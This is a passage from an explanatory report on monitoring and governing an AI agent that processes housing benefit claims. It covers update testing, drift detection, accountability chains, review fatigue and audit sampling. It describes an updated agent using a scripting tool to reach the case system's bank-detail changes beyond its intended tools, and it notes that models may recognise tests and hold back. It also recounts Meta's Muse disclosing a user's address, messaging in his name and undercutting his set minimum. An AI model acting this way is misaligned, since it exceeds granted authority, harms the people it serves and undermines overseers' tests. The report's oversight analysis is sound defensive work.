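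The agent's success rate rose from 2% before the update to 15.5% after it. The rise is about 4.9 times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The agent declined 25 tasks before the update and 23 after, so greater willingness to attempt tasks does not explain the rise either.

Of the 31 successes, 24 are in two groups, and their traces show the updated model using the agent's scripting tool to send requests directly to the case system, which accepts changes from the agent's account. The tool was provided for adding up irregular incomes. The office had thought that the agent could not change bank details because it had no tool for doing so, but that was true of the old model only because it never found this route. The recipient check would still have held a payment to the new account, but it is now the only barrier left of the two the office had been counting on.

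The office wrote its decision rule before the test:

- *Accept* the update if no group has more than two extra successes and ordinary claims are no worse.
- *Restrict* the agent if the rise comes from a tool or permission that the office can remove or narrow.
- *Reapprove* the system, with a new risk assessment, if the office cannot explain or contain the rise, or if the restriction changes what it approved.

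The office pins the old version while it investigates. If the provider had already withdrawn that version, the office would have to switch off the scripting tool at once and pass claims with irregular incomes to caseworkers. The office then blocks the tool's network access and runs the update through all the tasks again. The total falls to 8. The tool can no longer fetch exchange rates, so caseworkers take over about 15 claims a week from households with foreign income. This changes the approved arrangement, so the head of benefits has to sign a new baseline.

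The remaining difference between 8 and 4 successes could easily be chance. Bhardwaj's *AgentAssay* labels such results "inconclusive", which means the operator needs more runs before it can pass or fail the update. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point fall in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, so testing 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 a run would cost $25,000 to $75,000. For a fall from 90% to 80%, 100 runs are enough only if the office already knows the old rate exactly. If it has to estimate both rates, it needs about 215 runs of each version. But Bhardwaj's own 7,605 test runs cost only $227, or three cents each, and stopping as soon as the answer was clear reduced the number of runs by 78%.

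The office should keep the original result of 4 out of 200 on file even after it approves a new one. If it compared each update only with the one before, the total could rise from 4 to 8, 13 and then 19 without any single increase causing alarm.

### Tracking behaviour between tests

Monthly tests leave gaps, and an operator can use them to look for changes in behaviour. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, describe a monitoring framework, developed largely at Barclays bank, that compares an agent's current behaviour with a separate baseline for each goal. For each goal, MI9 stores how often the agent uses each tool, which types of event occur and in what order. It measures the distance between the old and new patterns with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

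JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q ÷ M)

P and Q are the shares of each kind of action in the baseline and recent periods, M is the average of P and Q, and the sums run over all kinds of action. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two periods have no kind of action in common.

An invented example shows why comparisons should account for the agent's goal. An agent spends 20% of its actions on letters when deciding claims and 80% when chasing missing evidence. If chasing evidence grows from a quarter of its actions to half, the overall share of letters rises from 35% to 50%. This gives a divergence of 0.017, even though the agent pursues each goal exactly as before. Comparing its actions separately for each goal gives 0 for both. If letters instead rise from 20% to 40% of its actions when deciding claims, the comparison for that goal gives 0.035.

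For measurements such as response time, MI9 uses the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of old and new values. MI9 bases its thresholds on past variation. Persistent drift prompts closer attention, which may lead to one of MI9's containment levels.

This approach assumes that the operator records at least the agent's actions, that events arrive in roughly the right order, and that the baseline period was sound. It also needs a reliable label for the agent's goal, because an agent that could choose its own label might escape comparison. MI9 therefore checks a declared change of goal against the agent's behaviour. In the benefit office, the case system can supply the label.

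Wang and colleagues tested the whole MI9 framework on 1,033 synthetic scenarios and report that it detected 99.81% of violations. Language models wrote the scenarios and judged the results. The figure covers all six of MI9's mechanisms together, so it does not show how well drift detection works alone. The researchers say the framework still needs validation in live use.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, goes further and offers a mathematical bound on drift. A contract lists the conditions for starting work, the rules that must hold during it, the limits on actions, and the ways to recover from a breach. Hard rules allow no breach, while soft rules allow one if the agent recovers within a set number of steps. The drift score combines broken rules with the same divergence that MI9 uses:

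D = 0.6 × (weighted share of rules broken) + 0.4 × JSD

The weights are defaults that Bhardwaj and colleagues published in the later paper. If the benefit agent breaks 5% of its rules by weight and has a divergence of 0.035, its score is 0.03 + 0.014 = 0.044.

The bound comes from an assumption about how drift changes over time:

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Here α is the rate at which the agent drifts without correction, γ is the strength of the contract's corrections, and the last term is random noise of size σ. On average, drift levels off at D = α ÷ γ, where the corrections balance the agent's tendency to drift. With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.1 per hour, the long-run average is 0.2. The probability that drift exceeds that average by more than η is at most exp(−γη² ÷ σ²). If σ is 0.03, drift exceeds 0.4 at most 1.2% of the time.

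Bhardwaj emphasises that expected drift stays below 1 if γ is larger than α. This guarantee is weak because the score can never exceed 1. The formula for choosing γ to meet a lower limit is more useful, but it is valid only if α, γ and σ stay constant, corrections grow in proportion to drift, and the noise has no sudden jumps. A model update can break all of these assumptions at once. If it doubles α, the average in the example rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and a bound the office calculated before the update is no longer valid. The later paper similarly limits its reliability certificates to the model versions that the operator tested.

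Bhardwaj tested the software on 200 synthetic scenarios, and it found every labelled violation. This shows the software follows its own rules. In 1,980 further sessions with seven models, average drift stayed below 0.27. Low drift is consistent with the equation, but many other processes would also produce it.

Neither method would have flagged the updated benefit agent, because its pattern of actions had not changed. Both methods are more useful for noticing that the agent has begun to use a new ability, or that memory and habits have altered its work between tests. An unexplained jump in either measure is a good reason to run the 200 tasks early.

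### When a change needs new approval

Regulators also have to decide which changes are large enough to invalidate an approval. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that it meets the Act's requirements, if it undergoes a *substantial modification*. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose that the assessment covered. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented for the first assessment do not count as substantial.

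An operator can trigger this rule too. A benefit office in the EU that substantially modified its high-risk system would take on the provider's duties. Connecting the agent to a new tool could count as a substantial modification if, for example, it made the system's human oversight ineffective. Like the Act's logging duties, these duties will start to apply to benefits systems in December 2027.

The definition concerns compliance and purpose, so a gain in ability does not automatically meet it. The provider could argue that it had planned for routine model updates and that the benefit agent still met every requirement. The rise from 4 to 31 would be evidence against the second claim, but the Act sets no threshold for such a test. The office therefore needs its own, stricter rule for reapproval.

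The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices seek authorisation for planned changes in advance. A *predetermined change control plan* describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the methods for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Once it has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. Congress made this law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

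The benefit office can write a similar plan. It might allow a minor model release if the agent passes the ordinary claims and meets the "accept" rule on the 200 tasks, and require the head of benefits to approve anything else. Setting the thresholds early makes it harder for staff who like the new version to relax them. But the FDA's system relies on an outside regulator and on a manufacturer that controls its own changes. An office that rents a general-purpose model has neither advantage, and even the provider may be unable to list the next version's abilities.

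### Hidden abilities and hidden changes

A success on a test task proves that the agent can do the task under those conditions, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't. Some models can recognise a test, as Rao and colleagues noted, so the agent might hold back in the office's test copy. It might also fail only because nobody found the right prompt. The office should therefore treat 31 out of 200 as a minimum for what the agent can do.

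The operator can make the tests harder to recognise by using realistic documents, natural spelling mistakes and a normal day's volume of work. It can also compare the agent's results on ordinary test claims with its results in service. If caseworkers find 94% of live decisions correct but the agent scores 80% in the test copy, either the copy is unrealistic or the agent treats it differently. A match is only partly reassuring, because the agent might behave normally on ordinary claims and hold back on the suspicious ones.

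The tasks also cover only the abilities that someone thought to test. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* similarly notes that efforts to protect old skills during an update may miss damage to untested ones. The office can add a few new tasks each quarter based on incidents elsewhere, but it should report their results separately so that the total for the original 200 stays comparable.

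Operators often cannot see what a provider has changed. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues held complained of "information asymmetry in monitoring". The study also cites an exercise in which teams had to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. Operators of rented models usually lack it too.

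A contract can reduce the problem by requiring the provider to:

- offer fixed model versions and return the exact version with every reply;
- give 30 days' notice of changes to the model, its hidden instructions, its safety filters or its built-in tools;
- keep the old version available for 60 days after a new one appears, so that the office can test both and return to the old one;
- share its own test results for relevant abilities, and report promptly if it finds a dangerous ability after release;
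- permit the office's tests in writing, because standard terms may forbid attempts to get round controls;
- impose the same duties on any company whose agents or models it uses.

Urgent security fixes need an exception to the notice period, since a pinned version may contain a fault that attackers already know about. The provider can then give notice when it makes the change, and the office can restrict the agent while rerunning the tests.

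A city office may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. It could instead avoid silent updates by running a model whose weights it can download, which would change only when the office replaced it. The office would then have to maintain the model and apply security fixes itself, and it would still have to retest after changes to tools, memory, saved code and delegation. If it stays with a provider that promises neither fixed versions nor notice of changes, it should test more often and give the agent fewer permissions, because the model may change on any day.

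## Checking that someone can answer for each action

Suppose a provider changes its model overnight, and the next morning the benefit agent underpays a household by £300. The household needs someone at the council who has to explain the payment and can correct it. The office can check whether it has such a person by applying three tests to each action:

1. The action traces to a named person.
2. That person knew enough to judge it.
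3. That person could have stopped it.

The office's baseline covers much of the first and third tests, because it requires an officer's name in every payment record and a working stop control on every shift. It has no condition for the second, so an officer can be named in the record and have the power to refuse a payment without understanding what she is approving.

The line of responsibility has to end at a person because an agent has nothing at stake. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, gives the example of a scientist who is tempted to loosen a check so that a failing simulation appears to succeed. She knows that this could damage her career, which affects her choice before she acts. Engineers can retrain or switch off an agent that does the same thing, but the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. DeBardeleben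 warns that giving future systems a stake of their own might not help, because a system that wanted to keep its authority could have a reason to hide its mistakes.

### Tracing an action to a person

If two agents and a nightly script share one account, the ledger can't show which of them paid a household £420, or on whose authority. Separate identifiers would show which program acted. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes attaching an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, so that anyone who deals with the instance can look up information about it. IMDA also recommends a unique identity for each agent, which the operator may tie to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. Of these, only the user is a person, so if the identity leads to a supervising agent or a department, the office also has to record a link to someone who can be reached at any hour.

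The office can show on whose authority the agent acted by using a *delegation token*, a signed digital statement that one party has authorised another. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) describes a design that extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. One token identifies the user and a second identifies the agent. The delegation token refers to both and specifies what the agent may do and for how long. For example, it might state that the payments manager authorises benefit agent 1 to pay claims until 6 p.m., up to £500 per household per week. The ledger would reject any request without a valid token.

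Longer chains are a problem because ordinary access controls usually check only the latest caller. Tallam proposes *composite principals*, identities that keep the whole chain of delegation. Each step must carry less authority than the one before, and an agent may do only what every member of the chain is allowed to do. Suppose the benefit agent asks a supplier's agent to check an address. The supplier's agent may read that address because the payments manager and the benefit agent may both read it. It may not export the claim file, even if it has a file-export tool that it uses for other customers.

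The office adds the task to this identity, so a request comes from "payments manager 042, benefit agent 1, claim 20417". The file store can then refuse that agent access to any other claim. Tallam's software narrowed authority correctly in every trial, but the trials ran the policy engine without a live agent.

A valid chain of tokens shows who permitted an action, which may differ from who caused it. If one agent misreads the rent and passes the figure to a second agent that makes the payment, both may have acted with proper authority, so the office also has to record where the figure came from. Nian and colleagues describe tracing causes across several agents as a largely open problem, and they replace the chain with a network of everyone who contributed when an outcome results from the agents' joint behaviour.

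### Attribution completeness

Nian and colleagues define *attribution completeness* as the share of relevant actions for which an auditor can recover the full chain of responsibility. A payment in the benefit office has five links:

- from the ledger entry to the request that produced it;
- from the request to the agent;
- from the agent to its task;
- from the task to the authorisation;
- from the authorisation to an officer.

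If the log captures each link 98% of the time and the gaps are independent, the share of complete chains is

0.98⁵ = 0.904, or about 90%

On a day with 612 payments, about 59 would have a broken chain. To keep 99% of chains whole, the log would have to capture each link 99.8% of the time. Whether the links fail independently has a limited effect. If each of the five links fails 2% of the time, between 90% and 98% of chains will be whole. The share is 90% if no two gaps fall in the same chain, and 98% if all the gaps fall in the same chains.

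A second measure, *attribution chain depth*, is the average length of the recovered chain, and a high average can hide incomplete chains. Suppose nine chains in ten are complete and the tenth lacks only the officer. The average depth is 4.9 links out of 5, or 98%, but the office can't say who answers for a tenth of its payments. The office should also list the chains that end before reaching a person. A short program can do this every night, starting from the ledger so that it includes payments missing from the agent's log.

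A complete chain can also lead to the wrong person. If caseworker 118 leaves her screen unlocked at lunch and a colleague clears 14 payments on it, the log will show her number on all 14. The office can look for approvals recorded while an officer was on leave, two sessions open at once under one name, or an account active for more hours than anyone works. People often share accounts because getting access for a temporary worker takes a week, so the office has to fix that delay as well as forbid sharing.

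Owners who have left are easier to find. The baseline compares the officer in each payment record with the staff list every night, but a delegation token that a former manager signed in July may still work in September. The office therefore extends the comparison to everyone who has granted an agent authority, including authority for scheduled jobs. When a manager leaves, her successor has to renew each delegation by a fixed date or it lapses. The office should keep the former manager's name in old records, because her successor has to correct a wrong payment from July but did not authorise it.

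### Chains that cross company borders

The supplier's address-checking agent may itself depend on a rented model and a mapping service. IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. It suggests how to divide the work this requires within the organisation and along the supply chain. The last column shows how its advice applies to the benefit office.

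| Group | Duties that IMDA suggests | Person in the benefit office (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Key decision-makers | Set goals, permitted uses, limits on data access and the route for escalating problems | Head of benefits |
| Product teams | Design, build, test and monitor the agent; teach users about it | Lead of the agent's team |
| Cybersecurity teams | Set baseline protections; look for weaknesses by simulating attacks | Council's security officer |
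| Users | Follow the usage policy, attend training and report faults promptly | Each caseworker |
| Outside suppliers | Accept contract terms on security, performance and data protection; offer limited access keys, agent identities and logs of tool calls | Supplier's incident manager, with a deputy |

If a supplier's contract or product leaves gaps, IMDA advises the organisation to reconsider whether the risk is tolerable. The organisation can choose another supplier, build its own system, or limit how it uses the product, for example by withholding sensitive data.

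IMDA offers this division as an illustration and assigns duties mainly to groups, so the office still has to enter a name and a deputy for each duty. The office also has to answer to households itself, whatever the contract says. The contract may let it recover the cost of a wrong payment from the supplier, but a household shouldn't have to find out which company's agent misread its address. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the May 2026 edition added practices and case studies on third-party agents. According to Tan's *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (2026), Singapore's digital ministry said in October that existing guidelines apply to the risks of agents.

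A supplier may be unwilling to name its employees in another organisation's log. The office can accept a role and a case number if the supplier keeps the name and agrees to disclose it in a dispute. The contract should also specify how quickly the incident manager must reply, and the office should test this by ringing the manager's number. A correct address does not ensure a quick reply. For example, OpenAI's notice about the Medicare portal went to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

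Identifiers help outside services only when agents present them. The agent at the Medicare portal got in without an account, and nobody had asked it for a credential that the portal's owner could have used to trace its commands to OpenAI. Identifiers are more useful at services that refuse agents without one, but those services have to be secure enough to keep such agents out.

### When approval becomes a formality

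The £500 ceiling originally held one claim in ten for sign-off, or 80 a day. Suppose rents rise until it holds three in ten, or 240 a day, and the office assigns two officers who each have six hours a day for reviewing:

2 × 6 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 240 = 180 seconds per case

The office had estimated that a proper review takes six minutes. At that pace, 240 cases need 24 hours of work, and the officers have 12. If they clear the queue every day, they must be spending three minutes or less on the average case. If 24 difficult cases take 15 minutes each, they use six hours, which leaves an average of 100 seconds for each of the other 216.

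The office can use three signals to find out whether its officers are still judging the payments.

The *override rate* is the share of requests that officers refuse or change. A low rate could mean that the officers have stopped checking or that the agent is nearly always right, so the office has to compare it with a separate estimate of the error rate. Suppose a fresh review of held payments finds that 5% are wrong, which is 12 a day. If the officers override three a day, they catch at most a quarter of the errors.

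*Decision time* runs from opening a case to approving it. If the average is 70 seconds, the 240 cases take less than five of the 12 available hours, so lack of time can't be the whole explanation. An average also hides the variation between cases. If officers spend as long on a simple renewal as on a claim with three payslips that disagree, they are probably not reading the payslips. A long decision time isn't proof of careful review either, because an officer may open a file and then answer the telephone.

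*Agreement on planted errors* is the most direct signal. The office adds 20 false requests to the month's queue of about 5,000, each with a mistake like those in real claims and an account number the ledger will reject. Officers know the queue contains such cases but not which ones they are. If they approve nine of the 20, they have agreed with the agent's mistake 45% of the time. With only 20 cases the standard error is 11 percentage points, so the office can't rank officers by this figure, but it can tell that something is badly wrong. The planted mistakes have to be as subtle as real ones, because an obvious one, such as a payment of £42,000, would test only whether officers look at the requests at all.

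The planted cases also test the officers' power to stop a payment. When an officer refuses one, the office checks that the request never reached the ledger and counts the steps the refusal took. If approval takes one click but refusal requires a form, a written reason and a manager's agreement, the officer can stop a payment but has a strong incentive not to.

A slow decline in oversight is hard to notice because no single approval breaks a rule. Each month the ceiling held more claims for sign-off and the officers worked a little faster, but every payment still had an authorised name beside it. Basir lists the erosion of oversight among the unacceptable states a system can reach through individually correct steps. His remedy is to restrict what the system can do, which here would mean limiting each officer to 60 sign-offs a day, or six hours at six minutes each. The two officers would then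 review 120 payments a day and leave another 120 waiting, so 600 households would be waiting by Friday.

That is worse for those households, but it shows the head of benefits that she has too few reviewers. She can assign two more officers, or raise the ceiling until it holds only 120 claims a day for review and have caseworkers check a sample of the rest afterwards. Without the limit, nobody has to make that decision, and the approvals gradually become a formality.

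### Automation bias

Officers who approve in 70 seconds when they have 180 may be showing *automation bias*, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. IMDA notes that this tendency is strongest when the system has been reliable in the past. After 300 correct payments in a row, an officer has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong, so a good agent's errors are harder to catch.

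Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a randomised trial in Pakistan. The 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors averaged about 73%, against about 85% for those who received the unaltered advice. All 44 doctors had taken a course on AI beforehand, so training alone did not protect them. The trial was small and used written cases instead of patients. It also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better on their own. But it shows that qualified people can follow wrong advice in their own field, and a benefits officer with three minutes per case is probably at least as vulnerable.

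IMDA advises training people to recognise common failures, such as an agent relying on an outdated policy, and regularly auditing their approvals. It also advises keeping approval requests short and clear. But a short, clear request can hide a mistake if the agent writes it. Suppose the agent misreads a rent of £480 as £840 and displays "rent £840, tenancy agreement checked". The officer could approve this summary with no way of noticing the mistake.

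DeBardeleben's rule is that the process proposing an action should not be its only approver and auditor. Under this rule, the sign-off screen takes its evidence from the original systems. It shows the relevant line of the tenancy agreement, and the officer types in the rent before the agent's figure appears. If the two differ, the payment stays on hold. This takes longer than a click, but the officer can't complete it without looking at the document. Extra confirmation boxes would not have the same effect. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, draw on earlier research to argue that interruptions help only when they make people think, and that constant requests for approval produce fatigue and superficial consent. They would place approvals before actions that are consequential, hard to reverse, very uncertain, or likely to affect other people.

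### Consent without understanding

A single approval can also cover many later actions, and the person who gives it may not realise how many. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's personal agent Muse handle his sales on Facebook Marketplace. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that Muse accepted an offer for a keyboard, gave the buyer Robb's home address and agreed to a pickup, all without Robb's knowledge.

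According to screenshots described in NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, the buyer arrived at about 9:15 p.m. and sent several messages. At 9:27 an automatic reply told him "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse apologised to him in Robb's name and told Robb about the problem only later. The screenshots show the keyboard priced at CA$15, which does not match the $600 offer that Mint reports.

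Robb first protested that he had not approved any of this. After going through the records with Meta, he added that Muse had asked whether it could send automatic messages to interested buyers, once or permanently, and that he had chosen "Allow Always", according to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*. The message template contained the pickup address, which he had entered himself. He had still expected Muse to ask him before accepting a particular offer. Meta said its review had found no breach of the privacy settings and, by Robb's account, promised to explain the permission more clearly.

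The case does well on the first of the three tests, because the records led directly to Robb's own choice. It fails the second because Robb thought he was only allowing messages, but people on a marketplace also use messages to make deals and arrange visits. The permission described a tool, and Robb judged it by the consequences he had in mind. He had some power to stop the agent, since he could withdraw the permission at any time, but between 9:15 and 9:38 he did not know there was anything to stop.

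For another item, Muse apparently suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set, and Meta acknowledged the error. A limits check could have caught that mistake because the agent went against a clear instruction, whereas in the case of the address, the check would have shown that the agent had permission.

According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), purchases need the user's approval every time, while for other tasks users can let Muse act without asking and choose how long the permission lasts. This protects users' money better than their addresses, even though a purchase can often be reversed and disclosing an address can't be undone.

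The benefit office has the same problem with standing approvals, such as "send routine messages to households without asking". Before accepting one, it can show the approver five specific actions and ask which she expects the agent to take on its own. The list might include a reminder about a missing payslip, a letter suggesting that a household withdraw its claim, and a message disclosing a household's new address to a former partner. If her answers differ from what the permission would allow, the office rewrites the permission. It repeats the questions every three months, because people forget what they agreed to and the agent may have new tools. The answers give evidence of whether the approver understands the permission, which a longer warning would not do, though it would be easier to add.

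### Observable but unaccountable

According to Meta, Muse also keeps a full record of its past and planned actions and of every permission the user has approved. So Robb could find out afterwards how a stranger had come to his home. Shi and DiFranzo argue that a system can be fully observable in this way and still have nobody answerable for its actions.

1. People use agents because they don't want to watch every step.
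2. The work of checking does not disappear. It moves to the software and procedures around the agent, which have to limit its authority, record its actions, interrupt it and repair its mistakes.
3. Organisations find it easier to record actions than to provide the rest.
4. A detailed record can then take the place of accountability. It leaves users to discover and prove an error when they can no longer prevent it.

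To support the third step, they examined 63 public sources on agents and counted how many clearly described each kind of control. Forty-six of the sources were research papers, and the rest were mainly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

| Control | Sources that clearly describe it, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Rules for the agent's use of tools | 40 |
| Monitoring traces | 37 |
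| Where a person or rule can stop the agent | 6 |
| Independence of whoever checks the result | 4 |
| Recovery from a wrong action | 2 |
| A way to challenge an action | 1 |

The difference is large, but it concerns what people publish. Researchers writing about how agents use tools have little reason to describe an appeals procedure, and a company may have one that it does not mention in its technical documentation. Shi and DiFranzo also chose sources that described in detail how agents run, so the sample does not represent the field. They say that the counts do not establish how common or effective undisclosed controls are.

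The argument doesn't depend on the counts. Shi and DiFranzo follow one action through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation. Suppose the benefit agent closes a claim because a household ignored two reminders, which had gone to an old address. The agent had permission, and an auditor could reconstruct the whole closure from the log. But the agent needed no sign-off, the claim was not in that week's audit sample, and no caseworker can reopen it with its original date. The household is left without its rent money, and the letter it receives gives no name, no reference number for the decision and no way to challenge it.

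Accountability in this sense requires answering to someone who can ask questions, reach a judgement and demand a correction. A log can provide evidence for that process but can't replace it. Different people need different evidence. An auditor needs the policy version and the permissions, while the household needs to know what the office decided, who is responsible and how to get the decision changed. The keyboard's buyer could not even reliably tell which messages came from a person. Robb suggested labelling Muse's replies "Sent By Muse".

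The office can test the last two stages directly. Once a month, someone from outside the team takes a letter about a staged claim, rings the number on it and asks for the decision to be changed. The caller records how long it takes to reach a person who can find the action, explain it and reverse it. The test fails if the call ends with only a promise that somebody will look into it.

Nian and colleagues argue that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". This is consistent with Shi and DiFranzo, because auditability can be necessary for accountability without being sufficient. If the office had kept no record of where its reminders went, an officer who wanted to help the household would have struggled to find out what went wrong.

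Only some kinds of accountability require records. Nian and colleagues define accountability as the ability to determine whether a system complied with its policies and to assign responsibility for violations, and nobody can do either without evidence. But the council can owe a household money even if the log is blank. The household can prove its rent and income with its own documents, and the council can pay the arrears without knowing which agent made the mistake. An office with poor records should therefore not make households wait until it has found the cause, or treat a missing log as a reason to reject a complaint.

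### Blame without control

Better tracing also makes it easier to blame the wrong person. Suppose caseworker 118 approves an incorrect payment after 170 seconds. An investigator can quickly find her number in the record. But she had half the time she needed, and her screen showed only the agent's summary. The decisions that led to this are in staffing plans and design documents that nobody has linked to the payment.

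The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human may take the blame and so protect the system and the organisation behind it, even if they had little control over what happened.

The three tests offer some protection if the office applies all of them before it assigns blame. When the named officer lacked the time or information to judge the payment, or could not have stopped it, the office traces responsibility up to whoever set those conditions. Here that is the head of benefits, who decided how many officers would handle 240 cases. To make this possible, the office stores the length of the queue, the reviewing hours available and the version of the sign-off screen with each approval. The same record would count against an officer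 who had six minutes and the original documents but approved the payment in ten seconds.

On this view, an employee can pass responsibility to her manager only where the conditions made proper review impossible, and a manager who can change those conditions is the right person to answer for them. DeBardeleben makes the related point that legal liability gives organisations a reason to be careful, but takes effect mainly after the damage unless they turn it into controls before the agent acts.

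The EU AI Act addresses the second and third tests more directly than the first. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26(2) requires operators to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For benefits systems, these duties also start in December 2027.

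Neither article requires an operator to link each payment to a named person or sets a minimum time for reviewing a case. An office could appoint two trained officers, authorise them to refuse any payment and send them 240 cases a day. It might argue that it had met Article 26(2) because both officers had the required competence and authority. The officers could reply that "necessary support" includes enough time to read the documents, and point out that they had approved nine of the 20 planted errors.

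## How many cases to check and when to raise an alarm

The benefit office has too few people to review 240 payments a day properly or read the traces of all 4,000 claims a week. Software can check every payment against the £500 ceiling, but a person has to judge whether the agent had a good reason to open a neighbour's file. For limits that need such judgement, the office checks a sample of claims. It has to decide how many claims to read and how much evidence should raise an alarm. All the office's figures below are invented.

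### How many claims to read

Suppose a fault affects a share p of claims. The chance that n random claims are all free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the office needs to bring this down to 0.05 or less:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

Reading a trace takes 15 minutes, a little less than deciding a claim afresh.

| Share of claims with the fault | Random claims needed | Hours of reading |
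|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 15 |
| 1% | 299 | 75 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 749 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 7,489 |

Reading 300 traces a week takes 75 hours, or two full-time jobs. That sample is large enough to detect a fault that affects one claim in 100. To detect a fault that affects one claim in 1,000, the office would need ten weeks of such samples, during which the agent would mishandle about 40 claims.

The same arithmetic limits what the office can conclude from a sample with no faults. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simple rule for complications they have never seen. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. If the office finds nothing wrong in 300 claims, a fault could still affect 1% of all claims, or 40 a week.

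Developers often test with far fewer cases. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) reports that common advice is to assemble 10 to 50 varied cases that cover edge cases and known ways of failing. Such a set helps developers discover kinds of failure, but it can't show how common they are. Even if 50 cases were random and all passed, the failure rate could be almost 6%.

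Measuring how often a fault occurs also takes more cases than finding it once. If three of 300 claims have the fault, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, so the office still doesn't know whether it affects closer to eight claims a week or 116.

### Checking risky claims more often

A random sample contains few of the claims most likely to go wrong. Suppose 400 of the week's 4,000 claims involve a recent change of address, which makes the agent more likely to open the wrong file. If a fault affects eight of these claims, a random sample of 300 has a 46% chance of including at least one of them. If the office instead draws 150 claims from the risky group and 150 from the rest, the chance rises to 98%.

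The office then has to reweight the results, because the sample no longer resembles the caseload.

| Group | Claims | Sampled | Faults found | Each sampled claim represents | Estimated faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent change of address | 400 | 150 | 12 | 2.67 claims | 32 |
| All others | 3,600 | 150 | 3 | 24 claims | 72 |
| Total | 4,000 | 300 | 15 | | 104 |

The weighted estimate of the fault rate is 104 in 4,000, or 2.6%, compared with 5% from the raw share of 15 in 300. Oversampling makes the overall estimate slightly less precise, with a standard error of 1.05 percentage points against 0.92 for a simple random sample. Oversampling is worth doing when a fault in the risky group would be serious or when the office needs a separate figure for that group. The office should record each claim's chance of selection and keep it above zero for every group, because weighting cannot correct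 for claims that had no chance of being selected.

Separate figures can also reveal faults that an average hides. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a fall in the quality of a language model's answers on one topic. A monitor that tested each topic separately detected the mild version of this fall, but one that pooled all topics never did at the same sampling rates, even when a strong model checked 30% of the answers.

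The choice of risky cases should not depend on a check that may miss the fault. In Li's experiments, a cheap model scored answers and a rule sent the borderline ones to a stronger model. The cheap model had given the faulty answers good scores, so the rule worked only by checking so many answers that it cost almost 90% as much as checking them all. The office therefore uses the application form and past incidents to pick its risky group, and keeps the random sample for risks nobody has thought of.

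### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an automatic check reads every trace and flags suspected breaches. It detects 95% of real breaches and wrongly flags 2% of sound claims. If 0.1% of the 4,000 claims contain a breach, the check produces:

- 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 real alarms;
- 3,996 × 0.02 = 79.9 false alarms.

Of about 84 alarms a week, only about four are real, or 4.5%. This happens because sound claims outnumber breaches by 999 to one, so even a small error rate on them produces more alarms than the breaches do. In general, if d is the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

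pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

Investigating the 84 alarms takes 21 hours at 15 minutes each. The office can reduce this time with a second check that looks only at flagged claims, for example by comparing the files the agent opened with the household's recorded relatives and former addresses. If this check keeps 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, about 3.4 real and 4.0 false alarms remain. Almost half are then real, and investigating them all takes less than two hours.

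The second check also discards some real breaches, so the office would miss about 30 a year instead of 10. But it saves 19 hours a week, enough to read another 76 random traces. If a single breach could reveal a family's address to a violent former partner, the office may prefer to investigate all 84 alarms.

The 5% also has to come from tests on claims that the first check flagged, because a second language model that reads the same summary may be misled by the same wording. If it kept half of the false alarms, 40 would remain each week.

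### Rereading the published tests

By these calculations, the published result for the agent gateway Aegis, which blocked 48 attacks, would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 6% even if those attacks had been a random sample.

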